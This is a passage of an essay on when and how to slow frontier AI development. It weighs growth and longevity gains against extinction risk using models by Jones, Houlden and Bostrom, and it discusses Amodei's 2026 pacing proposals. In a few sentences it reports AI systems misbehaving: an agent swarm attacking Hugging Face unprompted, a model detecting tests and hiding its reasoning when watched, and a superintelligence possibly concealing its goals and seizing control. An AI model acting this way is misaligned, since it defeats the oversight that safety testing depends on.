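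Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk.

### Rich and poor in the same gamble

Jones bases his calculation on an average American, but someone with less money gains more from growth and would accept more risk to get it. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent a year and γ is 2. A person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption. They would want to run the AI for over 11 years, at a total risk of about 11 per cent. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 times their annual consumption and would never switch the AI on.

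The model is unreliable at very low incomes. With γ at 2, utility falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, which implies that anyone living on less would be better off dead. Hundreds of millions of people live on much less, and they do not think this is true of them. So the model gives the direction of the difference between rich and poor, but not its size for the very poor.

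In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says that, for this reason, poorer countries may be more willing to take the risk. He also worries that the entrepreneurs building AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

This makes the extra years of extreme poverty the strongest economic reason to hurry. But the model raises everyone's income by the same percentage, and real growth may leave the poorest behind. Richer countries could also send them money without risking extinction. If γ is 2, a dollar is worth a hundred times as much to someone with a tenth of the consumption.

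### When a pause buys safety

Tom Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extended the model by letting incomes grow by 2 per cent a year when the AI is off. Caution then sacrifices less growth, because society no longer has to choose between AI and stagnation. In the case that changed most, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15. In another, it fell to zero.

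Jones then modelled a six-month pause that cut the yearly extinction risk from 1 per cent to either 0.95 or 0.9 per cent, assuming AI would bring 30 per cent growth. The pause was worthwhile only if extra income kept its value fairly well, and even then only with a low discount rate or the larger reduction in risk. At best, it raised the value of the future by 3.27 per cent, and when it did harm, it lowered that value by around 0.4 per cent.

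The pause helps least when people value extra income least, because those people would use the AI only briefly anyway. Under Jones's simpler rule, a society with γ at 2 would run this faster AI for about five years, at a total risk of about 5 per cent, so cutting the yearly risk by a tenth lowers that total by only about half a percentage point. A society with γ at 1 would run it for 80 years and probably die out, so it has far more to gain from making each year safer. This result assumes that a society can switch the AI off and keep the wealth. If the danger comes all at once when the AI is launched, a short run does not avoid it, and cautious people have more reason to want a pause.

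Houlden also calculated how long a pause should last if each year of it cut the risk by about 10 or 20 per cent. In two cases, the best pauses were 5 and 13 years, which lowered the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.6 and 0.27 per cent respectively. In many others, the best choice was not to pause. In August 2025, however, he reported that an error had made his code settle on answers that were better than similar ones but not the best available. His new code finds worthwhile pauses for some of the values he tested, so the original results probably understate the case for pausing.

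Binder's survival-only model recommended waiting 23 years with a similar rate of improvement. Houlden also counts the income that people miss during the pause, but not the people who die before the AI can produce cures. He also leaves out a benefit of pausing, which is the chance to learn whether the AI is dangerous. He stresses that a pause makes AI safer only if someone invests in safety while it lasts.

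### How much to spend on safety

Jones took up that investment in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He assumed that AI development would go ahead and asked what share of its income a society should spend on making AI less dangerous.

Jones begins with COVID-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Americans reduced economic activity by nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response, although he does not claim that this was the right amount. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year.

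The best level of spending also depends on how much it reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction over the next ten years, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The case also assumes that people care only about their own lives and that γ is 2. Under these assumptions, they should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

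| Change from the main case | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5 |

Spending so much money for a third of a percentage point is worthwhile for the same reason that high growth justifies so little risk. On the curve from Jones's earlier paper, giving up 15.8 per cent of income lowers utility by only about 3 per cent when γ is 2.

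Nobody knows how effective the spending would be, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of the runs. In 33.1 per cent, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In the main case, spending nothing would be best if the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose for the inputs, and he told Dave Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number is. Even 1 per cent of GDP would be thousands of times Ord's estimate of the world's spending on existential risk.

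Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes, without appeal to the far future. They think this matters politically, because an argument based on all future generations would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and a democratic government could not adopt it.

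## Bostrom's 2026 model: when people now alive should want superintelligence

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when people now alive should want superintelligence to be launched, if they care about how long and how well they live. A policy that serves only these people can still involve enormous risks. He compares a launch to surgery for severe heart disease, where the patient may die on the operating table but will die soon without the operation. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because people who decline superintelligence still grow old and die.

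### Launch now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching at once and never launching. He puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, since people worldwide live to about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's chance of dying at about 0.07 per cent a year, as it is now for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

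(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below 97 per cent. More generally, the break-even risk is

*x* = 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good life is before and after. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent. If life also became twice as good, it would be 67 per cent.

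Bostrom does not call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. When a reader of the forum version took the figure that way, Bostrom replied that this could be highly misleading. The calculation shows only when a launch raises life expectancy. It leaves out who gains and whether a thousandth year of life is worth as much as a fiftieth. For risk, the formula also uses the chance that everyone dies, which may be lower than the chance that the AI has the wrong goals, because such an AI might leave some people alive.

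The break-even risk of 97 per cent depends heavily on valuing distant years as much as near ones. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the 40 remaining years in Bostrom's model count as about 18 and the 1,400 years as about 33, so the break-even risk falls to 44 per cent.

It also depends on death being the worst outcome. Another reader objected that a few powerful people might control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a life in servitude lasted as long as the life that success would bring, and was as bad as that life would be good, each percentage point of the risk of servitude would cancel one percentage point of the chance of success.

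### How long to wait for a safer launch

Few people want to ban superintelligence forever, so it is more useful to compare launching it now with launching it later, after more safety work. Binder's rule weighs each year's improvement in safety against the chance that something else destroys humanity that year. Bostrom instead weighs that improvement against each person's chance of dying, which he sets at 2.5 per cent a year. That is 25 times the 0.1 per cent background extinction risk used with Binder's model, so the best delay is much shorter.

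Suppose safety work cuts the launch risk by a fraction *g* each year. People now alive then do best if the launch happens once the risk has fallen to

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).

If *g* is 10 per cent, *p** is about 18.6 per cent. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall from 50 per cent to that level. Waiting raises expected remaining life from 700 years to about 910, even though in the model a fifth of the people now alive die before the launch. These figures, and those in the next two tables, are calculated from Bostrom's formulas, not quoted from his paper.

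| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch at once | launch at once | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |
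| *Risk at which to stop waiting* | *69%* | *19%* | *3.4%* | *1.0%* |

Bostrom's own table covers starting risks from 1 to 99 per cent, and he describes the same pattern. When the risk is low, it is usually best to launch at once. When it is higher, the best wait is typically less than ten years, unless the risk is very high and safety work is slow. Fast safety progress shortens the wait because the work is soon done. Very slow progress can also shorten it, because people die while the launch gets hardly any safer. If the starting risk is above 97 per cent and safety work achieves nothing, the best policy is never to launch.

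The 2.5 per cent death rate makes waiting look worse than it is. It gives the right average, 40 more years of life, but puts too many of the deaths in the near future. Only about 0.8 per cent of people die each year, because most people now alive will die several decades from now. The formula should use the death rate at the time of the decision. With 0.8 per cent, the risk at launch in the example should fall to about 6 per cent, and the best wait roughly doubles, from 9.4 years to 19. The true best wait is somewhat shorter, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Still, this correction helps gradualists more than most of Bostrom's later refinements.

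### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom next changes the model's assumptions about what people value. The table shows one example, in which the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. Each row adds an assumption to those in the row above.

| Assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
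| Life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| People are averse to risk | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting favors a later launch if superintelligence would only lengthen life, but an earlier one if it would also make life much better. Without discounting, doubling the quality of life would barely change the best launch date, because 1,400 years of life is already such a large gain.

Making life still better has less and less effect on the best wait, which would be 4.1 years if life became ten times as good and 3.6 years even if it became infinitely good. When the gain is that large, people mainly want the best chance of getting it. At a risk of 50 per cent, another year of safety work raises that chance enough to outweigh the deaths and the delay.

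Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. To model this risk aversion, he assumes that the value of a life rises with the 0.74th power of its length, adjusted for quality and discounting, so that doubling it adds about two-thirds to its value. This implies much less risk aversion than the curve Jones used for income. Bostrom takes the exponent from health economists' estimates of how people value ordinary lifespans. Nobody has had to choose between 40 years and 1,400, and people might be far more cautious about a gamble of that size.

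### Why the best pause comes late

So far the model treats every year of safety work alike, but Bostrom then divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, researchers do not yet have a system capable of superintelligence, so they study weaker ones and develop methods that may not carry over. In the second, the system exists but its developers have not released it. They can examine it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research.

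He expects this to bring a burst of progress. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for a few weeks or months, then at 25 per cent for about a year. Once the easier problems have run out, the rate drops to 5 or 10 per cent for several years and finally to 2 per cent.

Suppose the fastest stage lasts four months and the next one a year, after which the risk falls by 5 per cent a year. If the risk is 50 per cent when the system is ready, a 16-month pause cuts it to about 25 per cent. With the discounting, quality of life and risk aversion from the last row of the table, the end of that pause is the best time to launch. A 16-month pause before the system existed, with safety work cutting the risk by 5 per cent a year, would lower the risk only to 47 per cent.

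This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He finds that developers who could choose the length of both phases should often shorten the first, even when they intend to pause in the second. In one of his cases, the system would normally be ready in five years, but the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

The argument for speed in the first phase is weaker than the argument for a late pause. Bostrom assumes the rates of safety progress rather than measuring them. If researchers learned no faster from the finished system than from earlier ones, reaching it quickly would have no special advantage. People outside the laboratory may also need the first phase. Gradualists want them to have time to see what weaker systems do and to change laws and institutions in response. A model in which safety improves at a fixed rate cannot measure what is lost by cutting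 that time short.

A late pause also has dangers that an early one does not. A system that could kill everyone on release may escape from its developers during testing, or someone may steal it. In the model, all the risk comes at launch, so the pause itself is safe.

### Launching on the results of tests

Because nobody will know the starting risk exactly, Bostrom gives it seven possible values in a further version of the model. They range from 1 to 99 per cent, are equally likely, and average 50 per cent. Each time safety work cuts the system's risk by another fifth, the developers run a test, and the system's chance of failing it equals its current risk.

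By the time of the first test, the average risk is 40 per cent. If the system passes, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to 24 per cent, because safe systems are more likely to pass. If it fails, the estimate rises to 64 per cent. The developers therefore do better to base the launch on test results than to set a date in advance, launching early if the system keeps passing and continuing to work on it if it keeps failing.

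In Bostrom's scenarios, the tests always improved the expected outcome, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by making the launch safer. The improvements were small, which he attributes partly to his assumption that the tests were infrequent and fairly crude. The tests could distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one, but could not reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk.

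This version comes closest to what gradualists want, since each step depends on what people learned from the last. Bostrom acknowledges that it works only if the people in charge are willing to delay when a test goes badly. Dangerous systems must also fail the tests more often than safe ones. In *Full speed ahead!*, a critique of recent papers by Bostrom and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom warns that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would probably know enough about its situation to hide them. If such a system passed every test, people would become more confident without being any safer.

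### If medicine improves first

Waiting is dangerous in these models mainly because people die of old age and disease. If medicine prevented more of those deaths without superintelligence, it would be reasonable to wait longer. Bostrom gives the example of a breakthrough that cuts age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. It might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when the risk from launching could be minimal. Five years at today's death rate followed by 45 years at a tenth of it carry the same risk of death as nine and a half years at today's rate.

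People have reason to wait for the improvement as soon as they can see it coming, because they can then expect to survive longer without a launch.

In the example with a starting risk of 50 per cent, a tenfold fall in the death rate lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 32, and the launch risk falls from 19 per cent to under 2 per cent. But if people discount at 3 per cent and expect life to be twice as good afterwards, the wait rises only from 6.7 years to 13. The rise is smaller because they are waiting for a better life as well as a longer one, and better medicine does not make them less impatient for it.

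Bostrom finds a similar limit in his two-phase model. He lets the death rate fall to 0.07 per cent, the same rate as after a successful launch, as soon as the system is ready. This lengthens the best pause, but not dramatically unless the discount rate is low and the starting risk is high. Doubling the death rate shortens the pause modestly.

Bostrom thinks that if mortality changes suddenly around that time, it is more likely to rise than fall. New medicines need long trials before they reach many people, while AI just short of superintelligence could quickly help someone make a biological weapon or start a war. He gives this as another reason to keep the pause short.

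A reader complained that the paper models a medical breakthrough without estimating how likely one is. This matters because the main results assume a constant death rate until launch. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would lengthen the best wait, but replied that progress had been slow so far. He added that weaker AI might speed it up, which he saw as another reason for any pause to come late. Readers also asked about cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them. He thought there was a decent chance that existing methods already preserve enough for revival, but very few people sign up.

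Gradualists can therefore reduce the harm of delay through research on ageing that does not need superintelligence. This research saves lives directly and, if it succeeds, also makes a long wait for safety much easier to justify.

### The old, the sick and the poor

The best date differs from person to person. In the same example, with all years counting equally, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want a launch in about four months, while someone who expects another 60 should want to wait nearly 13 years. People in poverty or constant pain also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

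Many philosophers and economists think that policy should give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favors an earlier launch, since old, sick and poor people are worse off and would benefit from speed. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left to wait, on average, than people in rich countries, because their life expectancy is so much lower, even though their populations are younger.

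The argument depends on who counts as worse off. If it is the people with the fewest years left, the old get extra weight, which favors speed. If it is the people who have lived the fewest years, the young get extra weight, which favors waiting. Bostrom rejects the second measure. He imagines a child of 10 and a young adult of 20 who will both die at 30 without a drug that would let either live to 50, and there is only one dose. He does not think the child has the stronger claim just for having lived less so far.

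Bostrom prefers to compare whole lives. In rich countries, an 80-year-old will probably have a shorter life than a child born today, who will benefit from many more decades of medical progress. So this measure also gives older people more weight and favors speed. He is less sure about poor countries, where many children die young.

The main opposing view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, is that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. If so, the old have hardly anything to gain from extra years or to lose if the launch of superintelligence fails, while the young could lose decades. Bostrom agrees that this would make the best time to launch significantly later.

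Bostrom answers that extra years seem worthless to many people only because old age now brings illness, loneliness and dependence. With youthful health and living friends, a person of 90 might have as much to look forward to as a person of 20. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence against the idea that life stops mattering at 70, but it cannot show whether people would risk everyone's life to live 1,400 years.

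Families complicate these conflicts. A grandmother might want to delay a launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want to hurry it for hers. Bostrom guesses that these wishes roughly cancel out. But they would do so only if people cared about nobody beyond those already alive, and a grandmother may also care about her unborn great-grandchildren.

### How a pause can go wrong

The models assume that someone can choose the date. Bostrom warns that, in practice, trying to get the best date may produce a much worse one. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

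A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause later, when it would help more. If nobody heeded calls for a pause and no disaster followed, the people who had warned of danger would lose influence. A campaign for a pause might also turn some supporters violent, or push AI companies to unite against it and sideline their own safety researchers.

Developers could also evade a pause by moving to less careful countries or working in secret, and governments that had signed a treaty could cheat or accuse one another of cheating. If the rules exempted national security, AI development might shift to the military, where there would be less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Badly written rules might keep companies busy with paperwork that does nothing about the real dangers. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause,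 so that AI would advance suddenly once the pause ended, before society had learned to live with weaker systems.

A pause that worked could do harm too. It would prolong people's exposure to the dangers of existing AI and to other dangers that better AI might reduce. It might cause a recession and leave countries fighting over a fixed stock of wealth. Enforcing it could require a system of control that made governments more totalitarian. A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps deciding to enter the cold water in another minute. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each group may prefer to leave the launch to the next.

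His timing rule would not itself cause endless postponement, because it sets a level of risk at which to launch. As long as safety work continues, each year's decision-makers find the risk closer to that level. Endless postponement could still result from politics, or from safety work stalling during the pause.

Bostrom attaches no probabilities to the list, but his basic model gives a rough idea of how likely failure would have to be to rule out a pause. In the example, waiting 9.4 years raises expected remaining life from 700 years to about 910. A pause that might become permanent, leaving people with their ordinary 40 years, would still be worth trying if the chance of permanence were below about 24 per cent. If the pause could also make the launch more dangerous, a smaller chance of permanence would rule it out.

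How a pause is carried out also matters. Bostrom is least worried about a leading company that uses up its own lead on safety work, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the leader is only a few months ahead, which is too short for the 16-month pause in the earlier example. Longer pauses need help from competitors or governments. A government moratorium carries more of the dangers on his list, and a strict global ban would be the most likely to become permanent. He suggests that the United States and China could instead suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, possibly with inspectors to check that their biggest AI data centres were idle.

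Calls for a pause might also do some good even if they failed, for example by bringing in more money for safety research. Bostrom mentions this much more briefly than the dangers.

### People the model leaves out

The most common objection is that the paper leaves out everyone who has not been born. Haggstrom finds this startling from Bostrom, whose 2003 paper put safety before speed for the sake of future generations. Several readers of the forum version made the same complaint. One wrote that if a generation may risk any amount for its own immortality, and only AI can provide it, the conclusion follows without the calculations. Earlier generations that reasoned this way might have risked humanity's survival for any slim hope of living forever.

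Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and said that philosophers often work out what a single assumption implies. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. His critic agreed that governments give future people less weight, but said this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out.

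Even a little concern for the future changes the result considerably. Another reader proposed a test in which people wait longer than would be best for themselves, giving up a tenth of their maximum life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with a starting risk of 50 per cent, this lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to nearly 20 and cuts the risk at launch from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

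The same reader found a troubling implication in one of Bostrom's footnotes, which lets the launch risk be read as the expected share of people killed. On that reading, the simple model treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would refuse to kill 97 per cent of people on those terms. But that option leaves survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares about the future should find the 97 per cent risk of killing everyone even worse.

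Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that the lottery would also leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives. These are good reasons to treat the two bargains differently, but they rely on moral considerations that his model leaves out, and the critics complain that such considerations should count against the launch too.

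### Consent and what people want

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but nobody can consent to launching superintelligence on everyone else's behalf. Haggstrom thinks requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so he would settle for a solid majority of the world's population. He calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper never discusses consent.

Bostrom had answered a similar point from a reader of the forum version. He wrote that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. He expects that the processes that actually decide about superintelligence will not be the most legitimate, so the practical question is how people can nudge the outcome. His reply explains why someone might do the calculation, but not who may act on it, which is what Haggstrom wants to know. That question is harder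 because, by Bostrom's account, a launch date that suits the old may be far too early for the young, and nobody can opt out.

People also want things besides long, pleasant lives. The reader who raised consent mentioned happy children, a world that does not end and a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that his paper covers concern for relatives, and that AI might make the world easier to understand by explaining it better. He agreed that a wish for humanity to survive would need a separate analysis. But people alive now have that wish, so a person-affecting view that counts their preferences would have to include it.

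Haggstrom predicts that most people would find the bargain absurd. He imagines asking them what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and expects that even 1 per cent would seem crazy to them. He offers no survey evidence for this. Other readers noted that societies put very little effort into extending life, which suggests that most people want it much less than the model assumes. But people may care less about a treatment that seems impossible than about one on offer, so their present indifference is weak evidence of what they would choose.

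Both Haggstrom and the reader who raised the issue of consent feared that people would repeat the conclusion and forget the assumptions. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but he also states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison. Haggstrom has nightmares about policymakers reading the paper, and worries that it will encourage Amodei to press ahead. Haggstrom cites the paper's most extreme result, that an immediate launch can be best even at a 95 per cent risk of disaster. In the basic model, that is true only if safety work makes almost no progress and distant years count as much as near ones.

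Bostrom conceded that the paper could plausibly be misused in this way, as could much of his other writing, and said he was not particularly good at staying on message. In many of the paper's scenarios, the best policy includes a pause of months or years once the system exists, so it is a misreading to take the paper as an argument against all delay.

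## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the leading AI company that makes the Claude models, asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicted that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Like critics of delay, he wants those cures early, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still thinks companies should take longer over each advance.

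### From an extra year or two to 14 days

Amodei calls his proposal "pacing": companies would continue training new models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He gave two reasons for wanting this now. First, AI has begun to help build its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and he believes this has drastically sped up progress since the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

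He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic promised to allow this whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments would seek a wider agreement that included China.

Amodei answers the cost objection by arguing that the delay would be short and useful. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI reliably do what its developers intend. He sees little sense in the pause an open letter demanded in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to show the faults that matter, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom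 also argues for pausing late, on the grounds that researchers learn more from more capable models.

Researchers may need new methods as well as more time. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's Astra model, which detected about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. An extra year of the same tests would therefore show researchers little about whether such a model was safe.

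On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises them. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and the government could block models that failed independent tests. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors, and they would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

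Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait on its own. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

These measures would delay superintelligence by much less than a year. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waits in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In their forecasts, a 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The forecasting model is speculative, but this reason is simple and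 probably holds in other forecasting models too.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at the 14 days. He had earlier compared the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had understood Amodei to be proposing slowing to 50. He now thinks the proposal is closer to 85. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the Tech Trenches blog, adds that nobody outside Anthropic can check the six-week delay, because only the company knew the original date.

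### Why Amodei rejects a full pause

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want to lose the benefits of powerful AI or let authoritarian states build it first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first reason depends on how far ahead American companies are. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies six or seven months behind, but estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they could not copy and learn from American models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too. The article concludes that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think. That supports a slowdown of months, but the lead would not last through a ten-year pause.

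Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that safety will take years. He doesn't believe that anyone is a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume research only if China insisted on racing, and then as slowly as competition with China allowed.

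Amodei's second reason is the cost objection itself, which also counts against pacing, though less strongly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, the only obstacle is the problem of rivals. If he wouldn't, he must think that the benefits, or his confidence in safety, would justify going ahead even without competition. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would not support such a pause, and finds no explanation in the essay of why he expects to succeed.

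Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than either kind of slowdown, with a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. If some cures can only be found with superintelligence, the bill would prevent them.

### The opponents and their interests

Marc Andreessen gave the most extreme version of the cost objection in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called allowing them "a form of murder". Andreessen co-founded a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI companies.

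Andreessen's charge of murder assumes that the AI would have worked. If a rushed system killed people instead, the same logic would make the people who rushed it murderers, and the word would fit them better, because they would have caused the deaths rather than failed to prevent them. People also don't usually call a regulator a murderer for asking to see a drug trial. Without the word "murder", Andreessen's point is that deaths from delay count, which most gradualists already accept.

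Ravi Kumar S argued against Amodei's plan in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Time, 28 September 2026). He is the chief executive of Cognizant, which earns money by helping other companies adopt new technology, including AI, so a slowdown would leave it with fewer new services to sell.

Smaller AI companies object that a freeze would favor the leading ones. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, a report from the American broadcaster NPR, quotes a scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs and whose model is about six months behind the leaders. He fears that whoever had the best model at the time of a freeze would dominate the market afterward. The Canadian company Cohere and the search company Perplexity made similar complaints. Four customers have also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that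 an illegal agreement to slow down will delay improvements to the subscriptions they pay for.

Anthropic would gain if those companies were right. Its shares, which began trading on 19 November, rose about 8 per cent on the day Amodei published his second essay, although index funds had to buy them that day because a stock index was adding the company. NPR also discloses that it receives money from Anthropic. But nearly everyone with a detailed opinion about AI has a stake in it, so readers have reason to check each argument but can't choose between them by asking who would gain.

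In a June 2026 essay for The Atlantic, the computer scientist Emma Pierson argued for slower AI progress, although she could herself benefit from a cure for cancer. Andreessen claims to speak for the people AI might save, but Pierson shows that they don't all agree with him. Still, she can't decide for others that the risk of waiting is acceptable, and a patient with six months to live might well disagree with her.

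### The most that a year's delay could cost

At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay could result in at most 62 million additional deaths, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the 8.3 billion people now alive. (The earlier figure of 0.8 per cent assumed a population of eight billion.) This maximum assumes that powerful AI would have prevented every death from its first day. Even then, the delay breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points, counting every life equally and giving no weight to future generations.

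The same calculation gives an upper bound for the waiting periods, using Gould and Bostock's estimates of the delay they cause.

| Measure | Delay | Most lives it could cost | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each model | 37 days | 6 million | 0.08 points |
| 60-day wait after each model | 126 days | 21 million | 0.26 points |
| Amodei's "extra year" | 1 year | 62 million | 0.75 points |
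| Amodei's "or two" | 2 years | 124 million | 1.5 points |

How demanding these cuts are depends on the size of the danger. Paul Christiano helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots and sits on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. Speaking only for himself in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance that it would seize control would be something like a coin flip. He hopes people will do better than that, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses, and thinks companies should probably slow down now.

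If the risk were 50 per cent and a takeover killed everyone, the threshold would fall by half, because a delay would postpone cures only in the half of cases where people survived. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 50 to about 49.6 per cent. An AI that took over might leave people alive, so a 50 per cent risk of takeover implies a lower risk of extinction.

If the starting risk of extinction is 5 per cent, a year of safety work would have to remove about a seventh of it to justify a one-year delay. If the risk were half a per cent, even removing all of it would not justify the delay. People who think extinction is that unlikely, and who give future generations no weight, therefore have a consistent case against even a one-year delay. For anyone who does give them weight, the required reduction in risk is much smaller.

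Whether lives should be counted one for one also depends on what AI cures. If it cured cancer and heart disease but people still aged, each person saved might gain ten years. The average person would lose about 40 years to extinction, so the threshold would fall to roughly a quarter of its value, or 0.19 points. If AI ended ageing, people who died during the delay would lose the same very long lives as people killed by extinction, and counting one for one would be right again.

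### What holds cures up

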